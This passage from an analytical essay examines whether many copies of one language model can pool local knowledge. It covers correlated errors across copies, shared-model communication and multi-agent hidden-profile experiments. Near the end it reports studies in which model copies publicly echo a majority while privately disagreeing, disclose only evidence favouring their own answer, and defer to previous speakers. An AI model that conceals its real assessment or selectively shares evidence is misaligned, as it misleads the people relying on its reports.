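Cosmos Institute also argues that the manager pays closer attention because she has something to lose. If she gets the decision wrong, her reputation and business may suffer, and in extreme cases so may her physical safety. She has to weigh the risk to her reputation, her relationship with the client, her duty to the bank and her commercial judgement, and she cannot reduce them to one measure. Cosmos Institute considers whether reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, could produce something equivalent. It objects that a reward function cannot evaluate its own weights (the importance given to each aim), so the system could not tell if it was pursuing the wrong balance.

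A stake helps people partly by overcoming tiredness and boredom. A manager in her ninth meeting of the day may stop listening unless she has a reason to continue. An instance does not tire in this way, and its operator can pay for more processing whenever a case seems important. More processing does not always help, though. Beaumaster and Schrater ran Opus 5.5 at its maximum reasoning effort on 125 of the Hanabi games. It used 13 times as many tokens per answer, but its accuracy on players who had received a hint stayed at 86.9%.

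A stake in the outcome can also lead someone to look for evidence. A manager who would have to explain a default might visit the owner's warehouse without being told to. Whether an instance would ask for photographs of the warehouse depends on its training and instructions. If its developers rewarded tidy notes, it may write them without asking for any evidence. Badly chosen rewards can cause the same problem among human employees. A manager whose bonus depends on the number of loans she approves has a reason not to notice trouble.

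The essay offers no measurements of how much stakes improve judgement, and one set of data suggests that the effect has limits. Beaumaster and Schrater looked at players of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, who had judged whether the messages they received were lies. Although the players had a game to win, they were right about 91.4% of the messages, and they would have been right about 94.9% if they had trusted every one. Lies were rare, and the players wrongly doubted more honest messages than they caught lies. Acting on suspicion would still be worthwhile if believing a lie did more than six times the damage of a false accusation, which could easily be true for a bank. Face-to-face meetings with a long-standing client also offer cues that messages don't. But the manager's sense that something isn't right is an interpretation of the evidence and may be mistaken, and a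 bank that wanted to copy it would first need to know how often it is right.

### What a million second opinions are worth

If the manager is unsure, she can ask a colleague. The bank could ask a million copies of the model, but they would tend to make the same mistakes, so their opinions would provide less evidence than a million independent ones.

A standard formula puts a figure on this. Suppose *n* observers estimate the same quantity. Each observer's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two observers have correlation *r*. The variance of the sum of the errors contains σ² for each observer and *r*σ² for each ordered pair of different observers, which makes *n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

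σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

The average of *m* observers with uncorrelated errors has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent observers that the group is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) takes this formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish and applies it to language models. The *n* observers all count in full when *r* is 0 and count as one when *r* is 1. For values in between, *m* never exceeds 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.05, twenty copies count as about 10 independent observers, a hundred as about 17, and a million as about 20.

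The formula applies to repeated readings of one question, not to separate facts observed in separate places. A million copies reading the same loan file provide about as much evidence on that borrower as 20 independent opinions, but if each copy reads a different freezer's thermometer, they provide a million temperatures. A reading from Mill Road can't replace one from Station Street. Shared weights could still lead the copies to make the same mistake, such as reading Fahrenheit as Celsius on one make of display, but this would affect only the shops with that display.

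An experiment in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) shows the difference. A small language model read short, somewhat inaccurate memos about invented companies and estimated each company's quarterly revenue from the figures given. Bara combined the estimates as if they were independent and calculated a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. With one reading of one memo, the range contained it 94% of the time. With 32 readings of the same memo, this fell to 26%, because the range was much narrower but the average estimate was barely more accurate. With 16 readings, the range contained the true revenue 40% of the time when all the readings came from one memo, and 93% of the time when each came from a different memo.

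The model's errors in reading the same memo had a correlation of about 0.72. By the formula, any number of readings would be worth at most 1.4 independent ones.

A head office that receives reports from many copies therefore needs to know what each copy looked at. Suppose a default initially has a 50% chance, and a report predicting default is right 70% of the time. If a second report merely repeats the first, the probability of default stays at 70%. If the second is independent and equally reliable, the probability rises to about 84%. The two reports may be worded identically in either case. Bara tested a filter that grouped reports by how similar their explanations were, to try to find those with a common source. Changing the style of the explanations altered the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while quadrupling the number of real sources altered it by 0.04. A bank would do better to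 have each instance attach the source when it writes a report.

### How much models' errors have in common

Several studies from 2026 measured the correlation directly. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 fairly small models for rough estimates, such as how many piano tuners work in a city, and collected 2.5 million answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from three companies. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority answer among 100 people. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used ten models to judge the quality of answers. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for each correlation.

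| Study | Group | Average error correlation | Independent observers it is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 answers from one model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 answers from different models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 models | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Kohli | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 models | 0.21 | 3.5 |

The correlations come from different tasks, so the rows are not a ranking of the models. The value of a group of models also depends on what it is estimating. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that 32 models were worth about two independent votes when judging whether an answer was right, and between 2.3 and 3.8 people when estimating how human opinion divided.

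In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, the correlation within one model comes from an error that all its copies share. A model has a typical answer to each question, and its individual answers scatter randomly around it. Averaging removes the scatter but not the distance between the typical answer and the truth, which is the same for every copy. On these questions, that shared error made up about nine tenths of the variance in the errors. Teams of 30 copies reduced the error of a single copy by a median of only 1.7%, whereas independent answers with no shared error would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. Three rounds of discussion between copies removed 93% of the spread in their answers but did not reduce the shared error, so the copies became no more accurate.

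Telling copies to play different roles makes their errors less correlated in some cases. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), the errors of an "advocate" and a "domain expert" had correlations between 0.67 and 0.93 on six sets of questions. The correlation between the errors of a "sceptic" and the advocate was 0.98 on one set but 0.29 on another.

Models from different companies also share many of their errors, which limits the more obvious remedy of using different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. The more accurate two models were, the more often their mistakes matched, even if they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know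 Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models gave the right answer for 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, because the models that failed a question usually picked the same wrong option.

A panel of models can be useful even when its members share errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes 21 combinations of models and prompts that checked product descriptions in online catalogues. They were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet together they outperformed any single model. When an expert reviewed 100 unanimous verdicts that matched the existing label, none needed correcting. Kohli's nine models, by contrast, were wrong on about 9% of the items on which they all agreed. Unanimity may be more trustworthy for catalogue facts because they are mostly objective, whereas people often disagree about Kohli's sentences.

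People's errors are also correlated, though less so in these comparisons. Kohli estimated that a panel of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Beaumaster and Schrater found that human forecasters who worked in the same team and saw one another's forecasts were wrong together 1.15 times as often as forecasters in different teams. Forecasters who shared only the same training showed no such excess. Copies of a model that read the same file share both the information and the method.

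These studies measure wrong answers to set questions. Shared weights could also affect what copies leave out when nobody has asked them anything. Suppose a freezer's compressor changes pitch a few days before it fails, and nothing in training led the model to treat the sound as important. The copies' notes from a thousand shops would all omit it, so they would contain no disagreement that could alert anyone. Among a thousand shopkeepers, a few would probably notice the change, and one might mention it to the others. Keeping the sound recordings would at least let a later model, or a person with a theory about compressors, check them. Kirzner's mother is a similar case. If one copy has the marbles and the crying child in its context and fails to connect them, most of the others would probably fail as well.

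### Giving copies different evidence

If copies that read the same material repeat one another, an operator can give them different material. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, tried this on 375 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Each question came with up to 30 short extracts from web pages, all retrieved before the outcome. Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini all received the half of the extracts that best matched the question. Each extract in the other half went to only one copy. The copies made their forecasts, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to forecasts further from 50%.

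The study used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.25. The full system scored 0.178, compared with 0.193 when all three copies received all the extracts and 0.206 when the evidence was divided among the copies and they did not discuss it. When they exchanged probabilities without reasons, the score was 0.211, slightly worse than with no exchange. The other copies can tell from a bare probability that somebody has evidence but not what it is, so they cannot combine it with their own.

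Copies that each had only some of the evidence did better than copies that had all of it. The researchers' explanation is that identical evidence leads to identical errors. They treat each copy's error as coming partly from the shared extracts and partly from its own. If the two parts count equally and vary equally, the correlation between copies' errors falls from 1 to 0.5. By the effective-number formula, three copies are then worth 1.5 independent forecasters instead of 1.

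The advantage over fully shared evidence may be smaller than the main result suggests. Over three further runs, the full system averaged 0.189 (standard deviation 0.009), close to the 0.193 for shared evidence. The benefit of exchanging reasons looks more secure. The calculation also assumes that errors from the private extracts are unrelated, although the same weights interpret all of them. If the model relies too heavily on confident news reports, every copy will make that error, whichever reports it receives. The researchers also gave the copies text that somebody had already written, whereas at the loan meeting the reason for the change of supplier would become evidence only if the instance in the room asked about it.

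## What a shared model does for communication

Suppose the instance at the loan meeting does ask about the supplier and learns that the old one had stopped giving the owner credit. It then has to tell the copy at head office. Sharing weights made the two copies a poor check on each other, but it allows a shorter message here, because the sender can leave out whatever the receiver would predict.

### The cost of a surprise

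Claude Shannon's information theory, which dates from 1948, puts a number on the saving. If the sender and the receiver both give an event probability *p*, a code that suits their expectations spends about

−log₂ *p*

bits on reporting it, where a bit is a single 0 or 1. Likely events get short code words and unlikely events get long ones. An event with a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit. An event with a probability of 1/1000 costs log₂ 1000, or just under 10 bits. An event that both copies think 99.9% likely costs 0.0014 bits, which only makes sense as an average. Nobody can send a fraction of a digit, but a code can cover hundreds of such reports with one digit.

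The average length of a report in bits is the entropy, which Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) define in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* as the sum of −*p* log *p* over all possible outcomes. Suppose the grocery chain has a thousand shops, and each shop's freezer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given night. The entropy is 0.001 × 9.97 + 0.999 × 0.0014, or about 0.011 bits per freezer. Reporting on all thousand freezers therefore takes about 11 bits a night, compared with a thousand bits for a plain yes-or-no list. On average one freezer fails each night, and reporting that failure takes about 10 of the 11 bits.

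With a shared model, the predictable parts of a message take very few bits to send, but the unpredictable parts take as many as before. Better training reduces the bits needed only for facts that follow some pattern. The eight-digit serial number on a broken compressor takes log₂ 10⁸, or about 27 bits, however good the model is. The probabilities of unrelated details multiply, so the bits needed to send them add up, and a report from a particular place can contain many such details.

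The length of a message depends on the receiver's expectations, because the receiver has to decode it. If the Mill Road copy has a note in its context that the freezer has been rattling all week, it may give failure a 1 in 20 chance, and a code based on that estimate would need only 4.3 bits to report the failure. But head office doesn't have the note, so it could not decode that message. Copies share expectations only as far as they share context. Even with the same context, rounding differences of the kind that Thinking Machines found could garble a code that depends on exact probabilities.

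Ten bits is a tenth of what Hinton allowed for a spoken sentence, and few companies would notice sending so little data. Message length matters more on a poor connection. *Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams* (Rezazadeh, Chergui and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of drones that search a disaster area for survivors and communicate over a weak radio link. A status report in English took about 1,480 bits. A message giving only the square where a survivor was took 18 bits, and one with a new sensor record took 34. Such short messages work because sender and receiver have fixed in advance what a message can be about.

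A base station also merged everything it received into one map and broadcast it, so each drone could work out what information its teammates already had and what was still worth sending. The drones met the same mission targets with 1.2 to 8.5 times fewer uses of the radio uplink than the most efficient fixed schedules of compact messages. This did not require identical weights. In some runs, a language model planned for some of the drones and an ordinary program planned for the rest, and uplink use still fell by a factor of 3.2 to 3.5 with each of three different language models. Agreed formats and a shared record can therefore also shorten messages between machines that don't share a model.

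### Technical language in firms

People who work together also shorten their messages, by developing jargon. Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2006), in *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, model a salesman who describes clients' problems to an engineer. The two can learn only a limited number of words, so some words have to cover several problems. The engineer then has to work out which of them the client has. If word *k* covers *n*ₖ problems, this diagnosis costs *d*(*n*ₖ), which rises with *n*ₖ. If the salesman uses word *k* with probability *p*ₖ, the expected cost of a code is

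*D* = Σₖ *p*ₖ *d*(*n*ₖ)

The most efficient code has precise words for frequent problems and vague words for rare ones. Suppose there are three possible problems but only two words, and diagnosis takes one unit of effort for each problem that a word covers. The most common problem, with probability *p*, gets its own word, and the other two share one. The expected effort is *p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 − *p*. This is 1.2 units if the most common problem makes up 80% of cases and 1.6 if it makes up 40%, so jargon is most useful where the work is predictable.

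Shannon's sender transmits everything, and rare events take more digits to send. The salesman transmits only a rough category, which leaves the engineer to work out the details, and rare events take the engineer more effort.

When two departments with different problems need to cooperate, a code that serves both will suit neither well, but separate codes leave them unable to talk. Crémer and colleagues conclude that the firm should either impose one code or keep two and employ a manager as a translator. They find that a compromise in which each department speaks its own dialect of a common code is never the best choice. They also describe a case in which people died because of incompatible codes. In April 1994 two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over the no-fly zone in Iraq. The Air Force took "aircraft" to include helicopters and the Army pilots did not, so the fighter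 pilots expected no American helicopters there, while the Army pilots did not think they were breaking an order.

The trade-off arises because a person can learn only so many words, a limit that copies of a large model largely escape. One set of weights contains the vocabulary of bankers, refrigeration engineers and shipping clerks, so copies in different departments can use precise terms without a translator. But workplaces also invent words. If the staff at Mill Road call their freezer Bertha, an instance there can pick up the name from its context, but an instance at Station Street won't understand a report that Bertha is warm again. An ordinary word with a local meaning is more dangerous, because the receiver has no reason to ask what the sender meant. This could happen if one instance's instructions define "aircraft" to exclude helicopters and another's do not.

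### The same starting beliefs

Besides a vocabulary, copies may share a common prior, the same beliefs before any of them sees a private fact. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event (their probabilities after seeing their private facts) are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

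To prove this, let *E* be the narrowest statement about the world that is common knowledge between Ann and Bob. *E* covers several situations that Ann could tell apart. Since her probability *a* is common knowledge, she would have given the same *a* in every one of them, so the probability of the event given *E* is also *a*. The same reasoning about Bob gives *b*. Because Ann and Bob share a prior, both numbers are the probability of the same event given *E*, so *a* = *b*.

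Reaching agreement can also take little communication. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) describes a result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Two ideal reasoners with a common prior can bring their estimates within ε of each other, with probability 1 − δ, by exchanging on the order of 1/(δε²) bits, no matter how much information each started with.

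Identical weights seem to supply the common prior, since two copies given the same question and background compute the same probabilities. But the philosopher Harvey Lederman shows in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that Aumann's proof assumes more than the theorem states. Ann and Bob must have common knowledge of four things: what their shared prior is, that each updates on evidence by the rules of probability, that anyone who knows something knows that they know it, and that neither updates on a falsehood. In Lederman's examples, people share a prior and satisfy the other three conditions, but one of these facts is not common knowledge, and they disagree openly.

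An operator can help with the prior by telling each copy that the other has the same weights and instructions. The remaining conditions are harder to meet. A copy that reads Fahrenheit as Celsius has updated on a falsehood. A model may use a line of its context in one answer and overlook it in the next, so it does not always recognize what information it has. Language models also do not reliably update as probability theory requires. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models stated probabilities that were too extreme or too mild, leaned toward whatever the previous speaker had said, or changed their predictions because of irrelevant features of the prompt. Copies come closer to Aumann's conditions than two strangers would, but the theorem does not guarantee anything about them.

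A common prior still makes disagreements easier to interpret. If two copies of the model have the same instructions but disagree by more than chance and rounding would explain, one has something in its context that the other lacks. Head office can treat the disagreement as a sign of an unreported local fact and ask for it. Two loan officers, by contrast, may disagree because of temperament or training.

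### Agreement without pooling

Aumann's theorem is about whether two people's probabilities match, but matching probabilities can both be uninformative. For example, a corridor light might have a switch at each end, wired so that the light is on when the switches are in different positions. One copy sees the north switch and another sees the south switch, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. When asked whether the light is on, both copies say 50%. They agree at once, but neither learns anything from the other's answer. If one said "my switch is up", the other would know whether the light is on. Frongillo and colleagues and Kong and Schoenebeck both give an abstract version of this example, in which the question is whether two random bits differ. Kong and Schoenebeck call the result a "false consensus".

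The economists Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) had shown in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that such cases are possible. They proved that two ideal reasoners with a common prior and finitely many possible observations will always reach agreement if they take turns stating and revising their probabilities. But the probability they agree on may differ from the one they would have reached by telling each other what they had seen.

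The conversation can also look finished when it isn't. In *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023), two speakers say 25% four times between them, and then the first says 75% and the second agrees. The first 25% reveals nothing, because the first speaker would have said it whatever he had seen. The second 25% does reveal something, because the second speaker would have said 0% or 100% if she had made certain observations, so her answer rules them out. The next two answers rule out more possibilities in the same way, and the first speaker then has enough information to change his answer to 75%.

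This works only if listeners work out what a speaker must have seen to say 25%. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong stresses that this is quite different from haggling toward a figure in the middle. Copies of one model seem well suited to it, because the receiver can put each possible observation into its own context, see what probability it would state, and compare that with the message. But a loan meeting has an enormous number of possible observations, and a sentence about the supplier would be much less work for both copies.

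Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis described the failures as rare, and proved that for almost all priors a single round of stated probabilities reveals as much as a direct exchange would. The LessWrong review explains why with dice. Alice and Bob each roll a fair die and want to know whether they got the same number. The probability is 1/6 whatever either of them rolled, so stating it reveals nothing. If the dice are slightly uneven, so that a six comes up 17.0% of the time and the other faces between 16.4% and 16.8%, then saying "17.0%" reveals a six. But a speaker who rounded to the nearest 5% would say 15% after every roll. The finding that failures are rare therefore applies only to reasoners who state their probabilities exactly.

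Kong and Schoenebeck prove that agreement does pool what people know when their private facts are independent of one another once the outcome is fixed. Two thermometers in one freezer roughly meet this condition, since their errors are independent. Frongillo and colleagues use a related condition, that each fact is worth less to somebody who already has the other. The light switches violate it. Learning the position of one switch does not improve an estimate of whether the light is on, but then learning the position of the second removes the whole expected squared error of 1/4.

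Hayek's steamer example is more like the switches than the thermometers. Space for forty tons is worthless to somebody with no cargo, and the cargo can't be shipped without space, so each fact makes the other more valuable. If one copy knew about the space and another knew about the cargo, but they exchanged only their opinions of whether a good deal was available, they might never put the two facts together.

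### Exchanging answers or probabilities

Shi and colleagues work out how much depends on the form of the opinion. Their puzzle has a yes-or-no question and a chain of random bits, each equal to +1 or −1. In the version with three bits, copy A sees *b*₁ and *b*₃, and copy B sees *b*₂. Given all three, the probability that the answer is yes is

*p*\* = 0.5 + 0.20 *b*₁ + 0.15 *b*₁*b*₂ + 0.10 *b*₁*b*₂*b*₃

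A copy that lacks any bit in a product must count that product as zero, since the product is equally likely to be +1 or −1. If *b*₁ = +1, *b*₂ = −1 and *b*₃ = +1, then *p*\* is 0.5 + 0.20 − 0.15 − 0.10, or 45%, so the better answer is no.

If the copies exchange probabilities, A first reports 70%, because it can use only the first term. B infers that *b*₁ is +1, adds the second term and reports 55%. A can calculate that B would have reported 85% if *b*₂ had been +1, so it infers that *b*₂ is −1, adds the last term and reaches 45%.

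If they exchange only their preferred answers, A says yes. B's probability is 55%, so B also says yes. But B would have said yes at 85% too, so A learns nothing about *b*₂ and stays at 70%.

| Turn | Speaker | When they exchange probabilities | When they exchange answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 70% | yes |
| 2 | B | 55% | yes |
| 3 | A | 45% | yes |

More turns would not help, because every later answer repeats the first. Shi and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the first weight is larger than the second, however long the chain. With these weights, the copies choose the wrong answer whenever *b*₂ is −1 and *b*₃ is +1, which is a quarter of all cases. If the copies send probabilities instead, each message reduces the average squared error by the square of its weight (0.04, then 0.0225, then 0.01), and after three messages no avoidable error remains. The researchers also trained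 small neural networks on a longer version of the puzzle, and the networks behaved as the theory predicts.

The probabilities do so well partly because they also encode the earlier bits. Each combination of those bits gives a different number, so A can work out from "55%" exactly what B has seen. A chain of *k* bits needs up to 2ᵏ different numbers, so a long chain needs many decimal places, and rounding loses the later bits. Sending the bits themselves would be simpler and would use one bit each. Shi and colleagues have in mind cases where an observation is too large to send or the receiver could not use it.

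### Correcting a biased speaker

The method also needs B to report its probability accurately. Shi and colleagues describe two kinds of bias with one formula, in which *p*ₖ is the probability the speaker should state, *p*ₖ₋₁ is the previous speaker's message and *p̂*ₖ is what the speaker actually states:

*p̂*ₖ = 0.5 + *c*(*p*ₖ − 0.5) + *λ*(*p*ₖ₋₁ − 0.5)

A value of *c* above 1 exaggerates the speaker's confidence, and a positive *λ* pulls the report toward the previous speaker's side. Suppose B leans so far toward the 70% it has just heard that it says 71% when it should say 55%. A knows that an accurate message would have been either 55% or 85%. If A picks the nearer value, 85%, it gets *b*₂ wrong and ends up at 95% instead of 45%.

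An operator can correct for this without knowing *c* or *λ*. They collect past conversations whose outcomes are known and train a small program to predict the outcome from the speaker's stated probability and the message before it. If the answer has been yes 55% of the time when a speaker said 71% in reply to 70%, the program replaces the 71% with 55%. Shi and colleagues prove that with enough data this recovers the right probability in their puzzle, as long as different true probabilities lead to different reports. The corrected probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time.

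They then tried the method on six-by-six mazes. Two players each saw a different half of the squares. They exchanged messages for four rounds before each move, and one wrong move ended the game. The researchers tested one OpenAI model at a time (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini) on 30 mazes, ten times each. Asking the players to state probabilities instead of a preferred move helped GPT-4.1-mini slightly, but made little difference or worsened results for the other three. When a correcting program trained on 100 other mazes adjusted the probabilities, the average success rate after four rounds at least doubled for every model.

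Some of that gain came from the layout of the mazes. The route ran from the top left corner to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. A crude rule that overrode any preference for up or left and gave down and right 50% each did about as well as the correcting program for GPT-5.4-nano. For GPT-5, the program did somewhat better than the rule after several rounds, which suggests the model made some use of the finer differences in probability. Even with the correction, the language models did far worse than small networks the researchers had trained on mazes.

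Shi and colleagues also let players of two models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, read each other's full written responses. Success fell almost to zero, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it worked alone with the whole map. These are small or older models, and they were prompted to hurry, so stronger ones might do better. But message length cannot have been the obstacle. Each player saw 18 squares, each either wall or path, so 18 bits would have given the other player the rest of the map. The players could have written this down, but either they did not send it in a usable form or the receivers failed to use it.

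## Experiments on copies that each hold part of the evidence

The maze players failed although 18 bits would have completed each player's map. Their success rate alone can't show whether the senders left out information or the receivers misused what they got. This is easier to tell with hidden-profile tasks, which the psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985 to study human groups. The whole group shares some facts, which favour a wrong option. Each member also receives private facts, which reveal the right option when the group combines them. Members who judge alone usually choose wrongly, so a vote without discussion usually produces the wrong answer too.

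*PACE* (2026) gives a numerical version. Five agents choose among four candidates, each scored from 1 to 5 on ten equally weighted criteria. Every agent sees the scores on the same four criteria and on two of the other six. On the six criteria each agent sees, a decoy leads the best candidate by 6 points, but over all ten the best candidate leads by 38 to 32. This would happen if, for example, the decoy scored 5 and the best candidate 2 on each of the four shared criteria, and the decoy scored 2 and the best candidate 5 on each of the other six. Each agent would then count 4 × 5 + 2 × 2 = 24 points for the decoy and 4 × 2 + 2 × 5 = 18 for the best candidate, while the full totals would be 20 + 12 = 32 and 8 + 30 = 38. A vote misses the best candidate because all five agents count the shared scores, whereas fewer than two agents on average count each of the others.

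### The evacuation problem

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks, and gave it to groups of copies of one model. In one task, four copies choose where to send evacuees. All four read that a bridge leads to West City, where hotels have supplies ready, and that a tunnel leads to East Town, which offers shelter and volunteers. North Hill has only a school without privacy, and a mudslide has blocked its walking trails, although a driveway also leads up the hill.

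Each copy also has one private fact. One knows that the river is just below the bridge, another that a dam upstream will release water in a minute, a third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire has stopped the truck. The facts work in pairs, like the two light switches. The first two rule out the bridge and the last two rule out the tunnel, so the right choice is North Hill. A copy that knows only where the truck was going has little reason to mention it, and it hasn't been told that the others don't know.

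Human groups and groups of GPT-4.1 copies attempted three tasks of this kind. The human groups' accuracy was 12.5% before discussion, 38.5% after it, and 60.4% when everyone had all the facts from the start. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 0.8%, 23.3% and 73.3%. GPT-4.1 was more accurate than people when it had all the facts, but discussion closed only 31% of the gap between its accuracy before discussion and its accuracy with all the facts, compared with 54% for the human groups.

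GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks. The researchers chose them from 200 candidates because its copies averaged at least 80% on them with all the facts and at most 20% before discussion, when each had only its own facts. The low scores before discussion therefore result from how the tasks were selected. Discussion helped surprisingly little. Across 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, groups averaged 30.1% after discussion, while a single copy with all the facts averaged 80.7%. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1% after discussion, 31 points below its score with all the facts. Models that reasoned well alone did not reliably pool their facts well. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had the largest gap between the two scores, at 75 points.

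### What the copies leave out

Longer discussion did not solve the problem. On three tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 copies were right 10.8% of the time after 5 rounds, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20. Telling the copies that they had different information raised accuracy to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%.

To find out which step was failing, Li and colleagues tried stronger measures on 18 tasks. In one condition, software added all of a copy's information to its first message, so the copy had no choice about what to disclose. In another, an extra agent acted as secretary and summarised what the others had already said. In a third, every copy spent two rounds stating one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each copy then summarised the strongest evidence and voted.

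| What happened before the vote | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discussion with a secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two rounds of exchange, then a decision | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Forced disclosure | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The copies had failed to state the facts, although they could use them once they saw them. Identical weights offer little help with this. A copy in the evacuation task has eight facts in its context and can predict quite well what another copy would conclude from them, but its weights contain no information about which of the eight the other copy has. The operator who divided the facts knows this and could mark the private ones.

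The result of the two-round exchange is impressive because the copies were not told that their information differed, but short contexts probably helped. In the evacuation task, a copy states up to four facts over two rounds, which is as much as half of what it has. An instance with a thousand pages of shop records would have to be much more selective.

Discussion also helped less in larger groups. It raised accuracy by 34.8 points with three copies, 25.0 with four, 6.4 with five, 19.7 with six and 0.6 with seven. The groups of five, six and seven each worked on only five new tasks, so the differences may partly reflect the tasks. The overall decline still suggests that pooling the observations of millions of copies would be difficult.

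Copies may also withhold disagreement. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, tested nine models on hidden-profile tasks and asked each copy for its answer twice per round, once publicly and once with a note that nobody would see the reply. They counted a copy as withholding if its private answer differed from the majority's and it then gave the majority's answer in public.

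Their model of the process starts with a group in which nearly every copy is wrong. A copy with the right answer withholds it with probability *c*, and a copy that has done so adopts the majority's answer with probability *a*. If it speaks up, the others may reconsider, and γ is the net rate at which reconsidering leads to right answers. From one round to the next, the share of copies that are right is multiplied by

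Λ = 1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)γ

The right answer spreads if Λ is above 1, which requires *c* to be below γ/(γ + *a*). With γ = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, a correct minority can spread its answer as long as copies withhold less than about 55% of the time. If *a* rises to 0.9, the limit falls to 40%.

The measurements broadly fitted the model. Models withheld less when instructed to answer honestly and more when instructed to value cohesion, and discussion helped less the further a group was above its limit. Models that reason before answering withheld less often, but they more often changed their private answers to match the majority's, and they tended to disclose only evidence for their own answer. Discussion helped more when Mansuri and colleagues switched reasoning off in the same models.

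The copies' failure to state their private answers is only part of the explanation. When the researchers forced copies of four models to always state these answers, only GPT-4o-mini's groups improved. In the other three models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, public and private answers already agreed. The experiment also limited each message to a recommendation and at most one private clue, so it is weaker evidence about free conversation.

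One possible remedy is to tell one copy to argue with the others. In HiddenBench, doing this in groups of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% on three tasks but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. The Gemini copies were already sharing their facts, so an obstructive member could not help them.

### Up to a hundred copies

In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested much larger groups on 30 computing tasks at three levels of difficulty. They divided the data equally among 2 to 100 copies of one model. At the easiest level, one copy could collect all the results, for example to find the largest number. At the middle level, each copy mainly needed results from its neighbours, as in a running total. At the hardest level, data might have to move between any two copies, as when sorting a long list. The copies could message each other individually or all at once,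 or write to shared files.

DeepSeek-V3.1 had an average success rate of 36.9%, GPT-OSS-120B 16.9% and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B 8.2%. The method of communication made less difference than the model or the task. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 40.4% with broadcasts, 38.9% with individual messages and 31.5% with files. The next table shows how its success rate changed with group size.

| Type of task | 2 copies | 10 copies | 100 copies |
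|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting everyone's results | 85.0% | 68.7% | 40.6% |
| Passing results between neighbours | 61.7% | 28.3% | 14.3% |
| Reorganising all the data | 36.2% | 10.0% | 0% |

Part of this decline came from the amount of data rather than from communication. Each added copy brought its own share of data, so a group of 100 had fifty times as much to process as a group of two. A single copy of GPT-OSS-120B that received all the data for an easy task succeeded 96.7% of the time when there were two shares and 20.0% when there were a hundred. Groups succeeded 82.0% and 10.0% of the time, so dividing the work among a hundred copies halved a success rate that was already low.

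Liu and colleagues also classified the errors. In 37.2% of the runs they examined, a copy submitted an answer before hearing from enough of the others. In 29.9% the copies ended with different answers, and in 28.6% a copy received all the data and still miscalculated. A run could have several of these errors. In one task, 86 of 100 copies agreed on the number 146, and the other 14 gave eleven different answers between them. In another, a copy had all the data it needed but submitted 619 instead of 620.

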